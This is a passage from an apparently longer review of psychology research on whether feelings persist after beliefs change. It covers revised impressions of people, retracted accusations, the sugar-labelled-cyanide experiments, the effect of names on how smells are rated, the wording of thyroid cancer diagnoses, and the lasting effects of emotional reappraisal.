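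Klein, Hutchings and Todd (2021), in *Revising mental representations of faces based on new diagnostic information*, used the same approach with 285 students. The students guessed whether each of 64 good and bad acts was typical of a man called Robert, and saw the right answer after each guess. Some came to see him as good and others as bad. They then learned one more fact about him. Some who thought well of him learned that he had been convicted of child molestation, and some who thought badly of him learned that he had donated a kidney to a child he had never met. Earlier participants had judged these facts about equally extreme and revealing.

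The conviction lowered the students' ratings of Robert's character by 2.42 points on seven-point scales, while the kidney donation raised them by only 0.91. Removing a fear or a dislike means changing an impression from bad to good, so it may be harder than these experiments, in which a good person turned out to be bad, suggest. Cone and Ferguson did not find an immediate reversal from bad to good, and Mann and Ferguson designed the story of the burning houses partly to produce one.

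Klein and colleagues also found that a new fact can change how people picture someone. Before and after the news, each student looked at 350 pairs of blurred faces and chose the one in each pair that looked more like Robert. The researchers averaged the chosen images into composite faces, and 155 other people who did not know the story rated them. They rated the composite less favourably after students learned of the conviction and more favourably after they learned of the donation. Robert's imagined face also improved slightly when students who disliked him learned only that he had bought a soda, so part of the positive change may have come from receiving any new information. But the students had never seen Robert, and knowledge may have less effect on how an animal looks to someone who can see it.

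A correction also has to be credible. *When and How Implicit First Impressions Can Be Updated*, a review of this research, reports that information can change an implicit impression quickly if it is highly diagnostic, if people believe it, or if it reframes what they learned before. Doubt about the correction may therefore explain some of what survives, as in the experiments with painful shocks. A participant who half suspects that the man really was a burglar has a reason to go on disliking him.

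### Reminders, new places and threat

Researchers have also tested whether reversed impressions return the way extinguished fears do. *The robustness of implicit evaluation updating* reports ten experiments with 3,103 participants. The researchers made people dislike a stranger, then reversed this implicit dislike either by changing the meaning of the earlier behaviour or by denying that it had happened and supplying something else in its place. Two days later, the positive evaluations had not weakened.

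When participants then received unrelated negative information, their implicit evaluations turned negative again, which resembles the reinstatement of an extinguished fear. But people who had heard only good things about the stranger from the beginning, and people who had learned nothing about the stranger before, reacted to the negative information just as strongly. The old dislike had apparently added nothing to the reaction, which is hard to explain if it had remained intact beneath the new evaluation.

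The evidence on changes of setting is less consistent. *A Second Chance for First Impressions?* tested whether quick reversals apply only in the setting where people received the new information. Klein and colleagues cite it as evidence that reversals caused by one diagnostic fact carry over to other settings. But a 2024 study with a similar title, *A second chance for first impressions*, found a return to the first impression. Participants saw faces paired with positive or negative statements in one setting, then with the opposite kind in a second. In a third, new setting, healthy participants preferred the faces first paired with positive statements. Patients with borderline personality disorder preferred the faces whose later statements had been positive, but only when the statements were about the patients themselves.

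The healthy participants had received two conflicting sets of statements and no indication that the first was wrong, so they had good reason to retain both. Someone who learns that a supposed burglar was a rescuer does not have to weigh two conflicting accounts, because the second explains the first.

People may still associate someone with threat even after their dislike of that person has completely reversed. *Reinterpreting Negative Behaviors* (Korkmaz and Ferguson, 2022), a conference poster, describes two experiments in which participants judged someone who had harmed one person to save another. Learning the good reason for the harm reversed participants' implicit evaluation of the person who caused it, but they still associated that person with threat. This association could be left over from the first impression, or it could be a sound judgement, since anyone who will hurt people for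 a good cause is still capable of hurting people. The result suggests that researchers studying fear should not use a measure of liking to decide whether something still seems dangerous.

### Retracted accusations

Separate studies have tested whether false claims still influence people after a retraction. The earliest used reports of events, such as a warehouse fire initially blamed on carelessly stored flammable materials. Many people who read the retraction still mention these materials when asked why the fire spread. They do so less often if the retraction also gives another cause, such as arson. One explanation is that a retraction alone leaves a gap in people's account of what happened, and they prefer a false account to an incomplete one.

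In 2016 the political scientist Emily Thorson extended this work to people's reputations, and used the term "belief echoes" for attitudes that outlast the false beliefs that caused them. Participants read that a fictional political candidate had accepted donations from a convicted felon, then read a correction. They still rated the candidate lower than people who had never seen the allegation did. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) reported in *Did he or didn't he?* that this happened only when the candidate belonged to the party that the participant opposed.

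The restriction to opponents makes the echo harder to interpret. Participants may have kept a feeling they no longer had grounds for. But they may also have doubted the correction, or reasoned that a politician who attracts such an allegation has probably done something similar. In that case, the feeling would be a computed value, based on a suspicion that the correction did not remove.

Ecker and Rodricks, however, found no lingering effect. Their participants fully revised their opinion of a university student after the retraction of a claim that he had slapped his girlfriend. One proposed explanation is that a claim may be harder to dislodge when it fits other things people believe, as an allegation of corruption fits a low opinion of the opposing political party. In an earlier study by Mickelberg and others, a retracted diagnosis of schizophrenia or major depression also continued to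 harm people's opinion of a patient, possibly because it matched existing prejudices about mental illness.

Mickelberg and colleagues tested this in three experiments with about 300 people each. Participants read 27 statements about a man called John, most of them neutral. One statement described something bad he had done, and another was consistent with it but didn't prove it. In the second experiment, participants read that John had kicked his dog hard in the head, and that he had gone with his wife to have the dog treated for a head injury. Some later read that he had not kicked the dog. All participants rated John's likeability only at the end, because participants in an earlier series of experiments had given repeated ratings, which might have drawn too much attention to the retraction.

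The table compares these participants with others who had read a neutral statement in place of the accusation.

| Accusation | Drop in liking when it stood | Drop in liking after retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Affair with his best friend's wife | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Kicked his dog in the head | 1.51 | 0.31 |
| Cut down his neighbours' tree | 0.69 | −0.08 (a slight rise) |

After the retraction, about a fifth of the original damage remained from the accusations about the dog and the affair, but only the drop for the dog was statistically reliable. The accusation about the affair had initially done only half as much damage, so a remaining fifth would have been difficult to detect. The accusation about the tree left no sign of lasting damage. When Mickelberg and colleagues combined the three experiments, the average remaining drop was 0.13, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a drop of 0.35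 to a rise of 0.09, which is consistent with either a small lasting harm or none.

The dislike in the second experiment may not have outlived the belief. Participants who read the retraction also relied more on the accusation in their answers than people who had never seen the accusation. They still knew that the dog had a head injury, and nobody had given them another cause. If they thought there was a one in five chance that John had kicked the dog, losing a fifth of the original liking for him would be the correct response to what they believed.

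### Why some corrections leave a residue

The results make most sense if an impression also includes the conclusions people draw from the claim or label that started it. People use a label to interpret what someone does, and they look in their own lives for reasons for a test score. A correction that removes only the label or the score leaves these conclusions in memory, where they can still support the old evaluation. The students in 1975 still had their reasons, and the readers in 2010 still remembered a rude man. A fact like the fire leads people to revise their conclusions too, if they have enough attention to work out what it implies. It also supplies the missing explanation, as arson does for the warehouse.

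An impression can also reverse quickly without reinterpretation. Learning that someone was convicted of child molestation can destroy a good impression without changing the meaning of the person's earlier acts, because the new fact matters more than everything before it. Good news rarely has this effect, which may be why reinterpretation has mattered most in experiments on removing a dislike. Reinterpretation also only partly explains the results for retracted accusations. All three accusations against John came with a supporting detail that the retraction did not withdraw, but only one had a reliable lingering effect on impressions of him.

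According to the main rival account, a corrected impression stays in memory alongside its replacement, and the stronger of the two determines a quick reaction. The first impression has had longer to gain strength, so it tends to be the stronger one unless people reject it firmly and think hard about the new one. This account can explain why a first impression returned in a new setting when the statements about a face merely conflicted. It does not explain as easily why, in the experiments on reminders, people who had once disliked a stranger reacted to bad news no more strongly than people who never had.

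## Changing only the name, 1986 to 2025

The story of the burning houses gave people a new fact about a man they disliked. If a new name for something familiar gives people no new facts, their feelings about it should stay the same. In the 1980s, the psychologist Paul Rozin began testing this with ordinary foods and objects, and found that a name can itself affect how people feel.

### Sugar in a bottle marked as cyanide

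Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff (1986), in *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains*, tested 50 participants for signs of magical thinking. They borrowed two laws from anthropologists' accounts of traditional magic. Under the law of contagion, a brief contact can permanently pass a quality from one thing to another. Under the law of similarity, an image counts as the thing it resembles. After eating a piece of chocolate fudge, participants balked at another piece of the same fudge shaped like dog faeces. They also threw darts less accurately at pictures of people they liked.

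*Head versus heart* (Rozin, Grant and colleagues, 2007) describes how the 1986 research tested the effect of a label. Participants watched an experimenter pour sugar from a commercial package into two clean bottles, then chose which bottle to label as sugar and which as sodium cyanide. Most were more reluctant to drink sugar water made from the bottle they had labeled as cyanide.

People can usually learn something about a bottle's contents from its label, but these participants knew that this label reflected only their own choice. Unlike the name "deaf adder", it gave them no reason to change their beliefs.

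Nobody had feared the sugar before, so this is not a case of an old fear persisting after the reason for it has gone. The bad value came with the word "cyanide", and few participants can have learned it by being poisoned. Participants knew there was no poison, so a value computed from that knowledge would have been 0. Their reluctance looks more like the effect of a stored value that is attached to the word and transfers to anything labelled with it.

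Rozin, Markwith and Ross (1990), in *The Sympathetic Magical Law of Similarity, Nominal Realism and Neglect of Negatives*, then tried a true label, "not sodium cyanide, not poison", while the other bottle's label read "sucrose, table sugar". Participants again placed the labels themselves, and again showed some reluctance to choose or consume the sugar with the label that mentioned cyanide. Rozin, Markwith and Ross concluded that people ignore negatives in this kind of thinking. But the label also carried a red skull and crossbones with the word "not" in front of it, and "not" may cancel a picture of a skull less easily than it cancels a word.

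### A feeling that ignores belief, or a lapse of belief

The philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, proposes to explain such cases with a mental state more primitive than belief, which she calls alief. An alief links a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act, and a person's surroundings or thoughts can set off all three together. Visitors to a glass walkway high above the Grand Canyon believe that it will hold them, or they wouldn't step onto it, but many still tremble and grip the sides. Similarly, the label on the sugar sets off an alief that Gendler describes as "cyanide, dangerous, avoid".

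Gendler uses the 1990 experiment to separate alief from imagination. A person who imagines that a bottle contains poison pretends for the moment that this is true. A person who reads "not poison" has no reason to pretend this, yet still hesitates. Gendler concludes that alief does not involve accepting anything as true, even in imagination. If this is right, a label reading "safe to eat" should cause no alarm, although it means much the same as "not poison".

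Other philosophers discuss similar conflicts as "recalcitrant emotion" (D'Arms and Jacobson, 2003, *The significance of recalcitrant emotion*). This is an emotion that a person feels despite a judgement that seems to conflict with it. *How is recalcitrant emotion possible?* gives the example of Jane, who was bitten by a dog as a child and now fears a puppy she knows is harmless. Such cases are awkward for any theory that treats an emotion as a kind of judgement, because Jane would have to judge the puppy both dangerous and harmless.

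The sugar experiments also allow a simpler explanation. Labels on bottles are nearly always true, so a participant might briefly forget where this one came from and believe it, and that belief would explain the reluctance. Gendler rejects this explanation as incomplete. She argues that people hesitate to eat soup from a new bedpan even while consciously thinking that it is completely sterile, but she cites no measurement of what they were thinking as they hesitated.

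An experimenter could separate the two readings by asking participants to say what is in the bottle as they lift the cup. If their reluctance comes from a lapse of belief, it should end when they answer "sugar". It should remain if it comes from an alief, a feeling that does not depend on belief. Repeating the choice would also help, since a lapse should happen only on some occasions, whereas an alief should return whenever the participant sees the label.

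The existing evidence leans towards the view that the feeling persists regardless of belief. Rozin, Grant and colleagues report that people in face-to-face studies of this kind often laugh at themselves or almost apologise as they admit their reluctance. They seem to find their own refusal silly, so they probably have not forgotten the facts.

In the same paper, they tested whether people would spend money because of such feelings. They asked students and people called for jury service in Philadelphia to imagine a brand new sweater with the words "convicted murderer" printed on the label inside the neck. Some rated how they would feel about wearing it alone in their room for three hours. Others chose between it and a plain sweater, or stated how much they would pay not to wear it. The table gives the percentage whose answers showed no aversion to the label.

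| Respondents | Rating their feelings | Choosing a sweater | Paying to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, January 1994 | 33 | Not asked | 59 |
| Students, March 1994 | 30 | 36 | 55 |
| Jury pool, 2002 | 24 | 15 | 69 |

The same shift appeared within individuals. In one session, 32 students rated their feelings about this sweater and about one that a murderer had worn. In another, two months apart, they named a sum of money for each. In 19 of the 64 pairs of answers, the rating showed an aversion and the sum did not, while the reverse happened in one pair.

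Both readings can explain why money weakened the effect. A question about payment might prompt people to check what they believe, which would end a lapse. Or it might leave the feeling intact but make people decide that avoiding it isn't worth the money. The lapse reading has more difficulty explaining why between 31 and 45 percent would still have paid something, although they were answering a written question with all the facts in front of them. They need not have thought the sweater harmful, since it can be reasonable to pay to avoid an unpleasant feeling. But the payments were imaginary, and real ones might have reduced the effect further.

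Some philosophers doubt that there is a single answer to what the person believes here. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, argues that a person's judgement at a given moment can diverge from their general dispositions to act and react, leaving them in a state between believing and failing to believe. On this view, the reluctance to drink is part of the evidence about what the participant believes, not simply a feeling that didn't change with the belief, and asking participants what is in the bottle would measure only their judgement. Albahari (2013), in *Alief or belief?*, proposes that how we should ascribe a belief depends on context.

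### One smell under two names

Names can have more influence on how people respond to smells, because people are poor at identifying smells. A person sniffing a hidden carrot may notice that it smells earthy, sweet and very familiar, but still be unable to name it.

In 2001, the psychologists Herz and von Clef gave participants five ambiguous smells, each with a pleasant name in one session and an unpleasant name in another. The sessions were a week apart, according to Oxford University Press's textbook *Sensation & Perception*. They called one smell, a mixture of isovaleric and butyric acids, parmesan cheese in one session and vomit in the other. Participants found it much more pleasant when it was called parmesan cheese. They also found it stronger and less familiar when it was called vomit, though these effects were smaller.

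Cornell Kärnekull, Gerdfeldter and colleagues (2021), in *Verbally Induced Olfactory Illusions Are Not Caused by Visual Processing*, repeated the test with 32 blind and 32 sighted people. Participants smelled ten substances three times each, with 15 other smells mixed in to make the repetition less noticeable. Before each smell, a recorded voice gave a pleasant name, an unpleasant name or just a number. For the lemony substance citral, these were "squeezed lemons", "toilet cleaning detergent" and "twenty-six". The experimenter told participants to rate only the smell and disregard the names.

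On a scale from 1 (very unpleasant) to 9 (very pleasant), the average rating was 5.96 with a pleasant name, 5.25 with a number and 4.53 with an unpleasant name. Pleasant and unpleasant names each shifted the rating by about 0.7 of a point. The names affected blind participants more than sighted ones. Cornell Kärnekull and colleagues had expected the names to have less effect on people who had been blind since early childhood, because a name might work by calling up a picture of the source.

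Averages like these show that a name matters, but not whether an earlier name still has an effect after a new one replaces it. To test that, a researcher has to present the names in both orders. Suppose one group smells pine oil labelled "toilet cleaner" and, a week later, the same oil labelled "Christmas tree", while another group gets the labels in the reverse order. If the name "toilet cleaner" still has an effect, the first group should like the smell labelled "Christmas tree" less than the second group did. If the first group likes it more, the pleasant name has probably benefited from contrast with the unpleasant one. Participants who recognise the smell at the second session complicate the comparison, because they have a reason to doubt one of the names.

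The smell experiments also differ from the sugar experiments in what participants knew. Participants in the sugar experiments knew the cyanide label was false because they had placed it themselves. A person who hears "vomit" before an unfamiliar smell may well believe the name. Vomit is a good reason for disgust, so the low rating may be a computed value based on a false belief about the source of the smell. Telling the person to disregard the name would not remove that belief.

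Researchers often call these effects olfactory illusions, but philosophers and psychologists disagree about the term. Stevenson (2011), in *Olfactory illusions*, argues that such illusions are real and that people overlook them because they rarely notice that a smell has misled them. Batty (2014), in *The illusion confusion*, replies that an illusion needs an object that seems to have a property it lacks, such as a navy sock that looks black. In her view, when we smell, we perceive only that something has a certain smell, without perceiving any particular object.

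It is harder to tell whether someone has made a mistake about value. Stevenson treats an illusion as a mismatch between the world and a person's perception of it, which requires a correct perception for comparison. A person who enjoys the smell of the acids when they think it is cheese and recoils when they think it is vomit was wrong about the source at least once, but it is hard to say which rating of the smell's pleasantness was correct.

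### Does the name change the smell or the opinion of it?

Giving a substance a different name might change how it smells to people, or only how they evaluate and describe it. Ratings cannot show which. In *Odor discrimination is immune to the effects of verbal labels*, Cormiea and Fischer (2023) compare such ratings to someone's remark that the grass looks greener now that a grant proposal is finished, which few people would take as evidence that the speaker's colour vision had changed. Cormiea and Fischer looked for a measure that did not depend on people's opinions of a smell.

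Cormiea and Fischer chose brown sugar and black pepper, two smells that people in their earlier research had rated as much less similar once they knew what each one was. If the names had really made the smells more distinct, people who knew the names should have been better at telling the smells apart. The nine test bottles ranged from pure brown sugar to pure black pepper, with seven mixtures in between. In each of their 108 trials, participants sniffed one bottle and decided whether it smelled more like reference bottle A, the sugar, or B, the pepper. One group knew what A and B contained and the other did not. The analysis included 46 people from each group.

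For each person, Cormiea and Fischer fitted a curve to the proportion of "more like B" answers:

proportion = c + (1 − 2c) / (1 + e^(−a(x − b)))

Here x is the amount of pepper in the bottle, b is the mixture that smells equally like both, a sets the steepness of the curve, and c allows for occasional slips. A name might shift b by making someone readier to call a mixture peppery, without helping them tell the smells apart. If they could tell the smells apart better, the curve would be steeper. The two groups' curves were almost equally steep (p = 0.94), so knowing the names made no detectable difference to how well people told the smells apart.

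The result suggests that a name does not alter the sensory information people use to tell smells apart. A name may still change how people experience a smell, not just how they rate it. Cormiea and Fischer conclude that the brain uses one representation to distinguish smells and another for experiencing what they are like, and a name could affect only the second. They also cite an earlier experiment in which pleasant and unpleasant names for the same smell produced different physiological reactions as well as different ratings.

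A brain-scanning study covered in HealthDay's *Science Sniffs Out the Secrets of Scent* found a similar effect. When participants read the label "cheddar cheese", part of the brain region that processes smells became active, even if they were sniffing only clean air. The label "body odor" did not have this effect. The researchers could not tell whether the words made people imagine a smell or changed how the brain handled a real one. Either way, a name can produce part of the response to a smell when there is no odor, much as the word "cyanide" produced reluctance when there was no poison.

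The evidence on liking and disliking therefore favours a change in evaluation over a change in the basic smell, but it is indirect. Cormiea and Fischer used only one pair of smells, neither of them disgusting, and gave both their true names, so nobody smelled the same thing under the names "cheese" and "vomit". A bad name could also make a smell nastier without changing how easily people distinguish it from other smells.

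### What a doctor calls a tumour

The name of a disease can affect whether a patient has surgery. Papillary thyroid cancer is the most common thyroid cancer, and many cases are tiny and harmless. *Early Diagnosis of Low-Risk Papillary Thyroid Cancer Results Rather in Overtreatment* (Krajewska, Kukulska and colleagues, 2020) reports that for tumours of up to one centimetre, the risk of death is below 1 percent twenty years after surgery. When doctors monitor suitable small tumours instead of removing them, only 1 to 5 percent progress. Some researchers therefore ask whether patients would worry less, and accept monitoring more often, if their doctors avoided the word "cancer".

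In 2018, Nickel and colleagues tested the effect of changing the name on 550 Australian adults who had never had thyroid cancer, according to the American Thyroid Association's *Different thyroid cancer descriptions impact patient anxiety and treatment choices*. Participants imagined being newly diagnosed under each of three names, "papillary thyroid cancer", "papillary lesion" and "abnormal cells". For each, they said how anxious they would feel and chose between removing the whole thyroid, removing part of it and monitoring. The word "cancer" caused the most anxiety and led more people to choose surgery.

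In *Effect of Changes in Canine Thyroid Cancer Terminology on Caregiver Anxiety Levels*, Glasspool, Blackwood and Bowlt Blacklock (2025) adapted the design for pets. They asked 683 people, nearly all of them pet owners, to imagine that a vet had diagnosed the condition in their dog. Each person saw only one of the three names.

| Name of the diagnosis | Respondents | Anxious or very anxious | Surgery as first choice | Monitoring as first choice |
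|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papillary thyroid cancer | 246 | 78.1% | 71.8% | 24.5% |
| Abnormal cells | 212 | 59.3% | 53.8% | 43.9% |
| Thyroid papillary lesion | 225 | 34.2% | 39.8% | 57.5% |

The differences are large, and the word "cancer" does not account for all of them. "Abnormal cells" worried far more people than "thyroid papillary lesion", perhaps because its plain words suggest cancer, while the other name means little to most people. Glasspool and colleagues assigned the names by respondents' month of birth rather than at random, but birth month is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Their respondents came from social media groups about pets and veterinary medicine, and 92 percent were women, so the exact percentages may not hold for dog owners in general.

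These reactions need not conflict with respondents' beliefs. Those who read "lesion" did not know that others had read "cancer" for the same condition. A person who hears "cancer" reasonably infers a greater risk of death and becomes more anxious. The anxiety is then a computed value, and whether it is excessive depends on the real danger. It may well be excessive for a small human tumour. But Glasspool and colleagues note that thyroid carcinomas spread in about 71 percent of dogs, compared with 2 percent of people, although dogs rarely get the papillary type. The milder name might therefore reassure a dog owner who has good reason to worry.

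Most trials of diagnostic wording compare names that people hear at the start, rather than renaming something they already fear. Glasspool and colleagues gave each respondent only one name. Nickel and colleagues used a crossover design, so every participant responded to all the names in turn, but each name came with a new imaginary diagnosis. To test whether fear survives relabelling, researchers would first give everyone a diagnosis of cancer and measure their anxiety. They would then tell one group that doctors now use another name for the same tumour, with the same outlook, and measure everyone's anxiety again. Patients who learn that doctors no longer classify their past cancer as cancer have a similar experience, but they usually learn of a lower risk at the same time.

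## Giving an event a new meaning, 1998 to 2026

In reappraisal, people redescribe an event for themselves to change how they feel about it, without learning anything new. By contrast, a patient whose tumour gets a milder name receives the new description from a doctor. In the usual reappraisal experiment, viewers reinterpret an unchanged picture, and some researchers show it again later to see whether the old feeling returns.

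### A wedding instead of a funeral

In 1998, the psychologist James Gross reported that reappraisal reduces both unpleasant feelings and their outward signs. In *Rethinking Feelings* (2002), Ochsner, Bunge and colleagues used a brain scanner to study reappraisal in 15 women aged 18 to 30.

Each trial took 20 seconds. A photograph appeared, and the participant only looked at it for four seconds to let a feeling develop. Then the word "attend" or "reappraise" appeared underneath for another four seconds. "Attend" meant noticing the feeling without trying to change it. "Reappraise" meant reinterpreting the photograph so that it no longer felt upsetting. After the photograph disappeared, the participant had about three more seconds to continue. She then rated how bad she felt from 1 (weak) to 4 (strong).

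The women had practised beforehand, learning, for example, that people crying outside a church could be at a wedding instead of a funeral. No single reinterpretation works for every photograph, so Ochsner and colleagues told them to choose whichever was most effective.

For the photographs that upset each woman most, the average rating was 3.48 when she attended to her feelings and 1.90 when she reappraised. Neutral photographs averaged 1.08, so reappraisal removed about two thirds of the extra distress. During reappraisal, parts of the prefrontal cortex that help people hold a plan in mind became more active. The right amygdala became less active, but the researchers found this only when they used a more lenient statistical threshold or looked at that region alone.

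Many later experiments use a different technique called distancing, in which participants look at the scene as a detached observer would, or imagine that it happened long ago or far away. Researchers count both distancing and reinterpretation as reappraisal, but only reinterpretation changes what participants take the picture to show. A woman who distances herself from a picture of a funeral still takes it to show a funeral.

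### How much reappraisal helps

*Dealing with feeling* (Webb, Miles and Sheeran, 2012) combined 306 experimental comparisons of ways to regulate emotion. *Short- and long-term effects of emotion up- and down-regulation* (Diers, Gärtner and colleagues, 2023) cites the 2012 estimates as 0.36 standard deviations for reinterpretation and 0.45 for distancing. If feelings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 means the average person who reinterprets feels better than about 64 percent of people in the comparison condition.

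The result depends on what researchers measure. The textbook chapter *Emotion Regulation* summarises the same meta-analysis. For the broader group of strategies that change how people think about an event, it lists effects of 0.45 on reported feelings and 0.55 on behaviour, but no significant effect on physiological measures. This matters when comparing these results with the shock experiments, most of which measured sweating.

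Single experiments can produce much larger effects. In *Social good reappraisal as a novel and effective emotion regulation strategy* (2024), distancing lowered the average negativity rating from 5.89 to 3.65 among about 100 people, an effect size of 1.62. Some of the drop may reflect a wish to report success, because participants in such tasks know they are supposed to feel better and rate themselves seconds after trying.

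The largest test was run during the COVID-19 pandemic. Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-country test of brief reappraisal interventions on emotions*, randomly assigned 21,644 people from 87 countries and regions to one of two short exercises or one of two control conditions. One exercise taught reconstrual, which changes what a person thinks the situation is, and the other taught repurposing, which changes the goals they judge it by. Both exercises reduced negative emotions and increased positive ones.

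Reconstrual is closer to concept revision than repurposing is, and it may work less well on disgust. *The Electrocortical Effects of Repurposing and Reconstrual on the Regulation of Disgust* (2025) compared both methods with a negative description in 31 people. It measured the late positive potential, a slow electrical brain response that is larger when a picture is emotionally arousing. Between one and two seconds after the picture appeared, this response was almost the same after reconstrual as after the negative description. Repurposing reduced it, but the difference between the two methods was not reliable (p = 0.09).

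Reappraisal can also fail with events from people's own lives. In *Action control in emotion regulation* (2026), people whose parents had divorced felt no better in the moment when they reappraised a reminder of the divorce. People already know what happened in their own family, so they are less free to invent a kinder story than when they look at a photograph of a stranger.

### When the picture comes back

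If reappraisal works only through effort, the old feeling should return when people see the picture again without being asked to reappraise it, but if the new meaning has changed the picture's value, the feeling should stay weaker. A lower rating isn't enough to show that the value has changed, because people may remember their earlier reinterpretation and use it again.

Some researchers supply the new meaning themselves, so participants don't have to come up with one. Foti and Hajcak (2008), in *Deconstructing Reappraisal*, played 26 people a short description before each picture. Unpleasant pictures produced milder ratings and a smaller late positive potential after a more neutral description than after a more negative one.

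*Previously reappraised* (MacNamara, Ochsner and Hajcak, 2011) tested whether this effect lasts. Twenty-nine students saw 50 unpleasant and 50 neutral pictures, each after hearing a negative or a neutral description. For one picture, some students heard that the people were boarding an early flight, and others heard that terrorists had bombed the plane. About 30 minutes later, the students saw all the pictures again without descriptions and rated them for the first time. The table shows their average ratings from 1 to 9, where higher is more pleasant.

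| Picture | After a neutral description | After a negative description |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5.28 | 3.52 |
| Unpleasant | 3.47 | 2.55 |

Participants rated a neutral picture they had seen with a negative description half an hour earlier about as unpleasant as an unpleasant picture they had seen with a neutral description. In an earlier experiment with the same pictures and descriptions, other participants rated the pictures immediately. The gap in pleasantness ratings between the two kinds of description was 1.53 points in that experiment and 1.34 after the half-hour delay, a decrease too small to distinguish from chance. The gap in arousal ratings shrank more clearly, from 2.05 points to 1.28.

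The earlier description had less effect on the brain recordings. MacNamara and colleagues analysed seven components of the electrical response, and only one, at the back of the head, still depended on that description. The three central components that distinguished unpleasant pictures from neutral ones did not.

The students heard each description before they first saw the picture, so they had no earlier feeling about it to overcome. The experiment shows that a first meaning can last for half an hour, but not that a second meaning can replace it. MacNamara and colleagues also note that the descriptions may have changed where people looked.

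Denny, Inhoff and colleagues (2015), in *Getting Over It*, recruited 22 people and analysed data from 17. On the first day, participants mentally distanced themselves three times from each of 36 unpleasant pictures and looked three times at each of 36 others. The next day, in a scanner, they did the same once more with each picture, and once with new pictures. A week later, they looked at half of these pictures, mixed with unpleasant pictures they had never seen, for two seconds each and with no instruction.

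The right amygdala responded less to the pictures that participants had reappraised four times than to all the other unpleasant pictures. These included pictures they had looked at four times, so familiarity alone cannot explain the difference. A single reappraisal had no detectable effect after a week.

This pattern would fit a stored value that changes a little with each experience. If each reappraisal acts like an encounter with a neutral outcome, and the learning rate is 0.2 as in the earlier example, one reappraisal would remove 20 percent of the value and four would remove 59 percent. A 20 percent change would be easy to miss with 17 people.

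Denny and colleagues also looked for signs that participants were reappraising again. A prefrontal region that had been active during reappraisal was no more active for the reappraised pictures than for pictures participants had looked at equally often. In further analyses, the researchers found no sign that the prefrontal cortex was suppressing the amygdala's response. This suggests that the response had changed and no longer needed control, but such a small experiment could have missed some renewed reappraisal. The researchers did not ask for ratings at one week, so nobody knows whether the pictures also felt less upsetting.

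Other scanning experiments disagree about whether the effect on the amygdala lasts. Walter, von Kalckreuth and colleagues (2009), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Voluntary Emotion Regulation*, found a reduced amygdala response in healthy women who saw the pictures again after they had stopped regulating their emotions. Denny and colleagues report that the delay was up to 15 minutes and that a similar experiment found no lasting effect in people with major depression.

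Diers and colleagues (2021), in *Should we keep some distance from distancing?*, found the opposite. Both 10 minutes and one week later, the amygdala responded more strongly to pictures participants had distanced themselves from than to pictures they had viewed while letting their feelings happen. The same happened with neutral pictures, so the extra response may have had little to do with unpleasantness. In a similar experiment with 47 new participants, which Diers and colleagues published in 2023, earlier distancing made no difference at either delay. Only 30 of them returned after a week, enough to detect a medium to large effect but not a small one.

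The effects of reinterpretation may last longer than those of distancing, at least in what people report. Diers and colleagues describe an experiment by Andrea Hermann's group in which pictures that participants had reinterpreted still caused weaker negative feelings a week later, while pictures they had distanced themselves from did not. Yet the amygdala responded more strongly to the reinterpreted pictures. When the researchers compared the two methods directly, their lasting effects did not differ reliably.

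Zehtner, Neudert and colleagues (2023), in *Weathering the storm of emotions*, compared the two methods over 30 minutes with 57 people, who practised on each picture six times. When the pictures returned without instructions, participants still felt less negative about the ones they had reappraised, but their electrical brain responses were no smaller than for pictures they had only looked at. *Regulating the blink* cites an experiment in which the brain response was still lower after 30 minutes but the ratings were not. Those participants had already rated each picture right after regulating or viewing it, which may have affected their second ratings.

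The table lists the experiments for which both the delay and the number of people are clear.

| Experiment | What participants did first | Delay | People | When the picture returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacNamara and colleagues | Heard a neutral or negative description | 30 minutes | 29 | Ratings still followed the description, but only one of seven brain components did |
| Zehtner and colleagues | Reinterpreted or distanced, six times | 30 minutes | 57 | Weaker feelings, same brain response |
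| Denny and colleagues | Distanced, four times | One week | 17 | Weaker amygdala response |
| Denny and colleagues | Distanced, once | One week | 17 | No detectable change |
| Diers and colleagues, 2021 | Distanced | One week | 30 | Stronger amygdala response |
| Diers and colleagues, 2023 | Distanced | One week | 30 | No detectable change |

Reappraising memories has also had some lasting effect. The review *Controlling unwanted memories* (2025) describes an experiment by Holland and Kensinger in which people reappraised bad events from their own lives, trying to feel less about some and more about others. Thirty minutes later, they still rated the memories they had tried to feel less about as less intense than the others. Because the experiment compared two opposite instructions, the difference could have come partly from the other memories becoming more intense.

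A lasting change in the brain's response does not prove that a new meaning caused it. Baughman and MacNamara (2026), in *The Short‐Term Versus Long‐Term Effects of Acceptance*, asked people to accept their feelings about unpleasant pictures without trying to change them. Right afterwards, 33 of them saw the pictures again with no instruction. The late positive potential was smaller for pictures they had viewed while accepting their feelings than for pictures they had only viewed, though the ratings did not differ. These participants had not reinterpreted anything, so paying close attention to a feeling may sometimes be enough to weaken the brain's later response.

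The evidence therefore supports a modest effect on reported feelings that can last from half an hour to a week, especially after people have reinterpreted a picture several times. The evidence for a lasting change in the amygdala is weak because it comes mainly from one small experiment, and later experiments did not find the change.

### Choosing a meaning and believing it

People who reappraise an event choose a new meaning because it helps, whereas the woman who learns that her snake is a slow worm changes her mind because she now thinks the old classification was false. Ochsner and colleagues asked participants for the most effective reinterpretation, not the most likely one, so a participant who told herself that the photograph showed a wedding may still have believed that it showed a funeral.

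A person can also give an event a worse meaning when asked to. In *Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Correlates of Cognitive Reappraisal of Negative Emotion* (2026), 21 people lowered their negative feelings by an average of 0.56 points when told to decrease them, and raised them by 0.68 points when told to increase them. People can rarely change their beliefs on request like this. For example, nobody can decide that an animal is a snake and, a few seconds later, that it is a lizard.

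Distress that remains after reappraisal may therefore be reasonable. Suppose a funeral has a value of −10 and a wedding has a value of 0. If the participant still thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the picture shows a funeral, its computed value is −9, however vividly she imagines a wedding. A failed reappraisal, or a feeling that returns a week later, doesn't show that a value can survive a real change of concept, because the concept may never have changed.

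Successes are more informative than failures. If a picture still feels less upsetting half an hour after a viewer imagined a kinder interpretation, and the viewer never believed it, then imagining a different meaning can change a feeling without changing a belief. It would be surprising if an interpretation the viewer believed had less effect, but the experiments do not rule this out. Viewers may also come to believe an interpretation after telling it to themselves six times, so the effect could still depend on belief.

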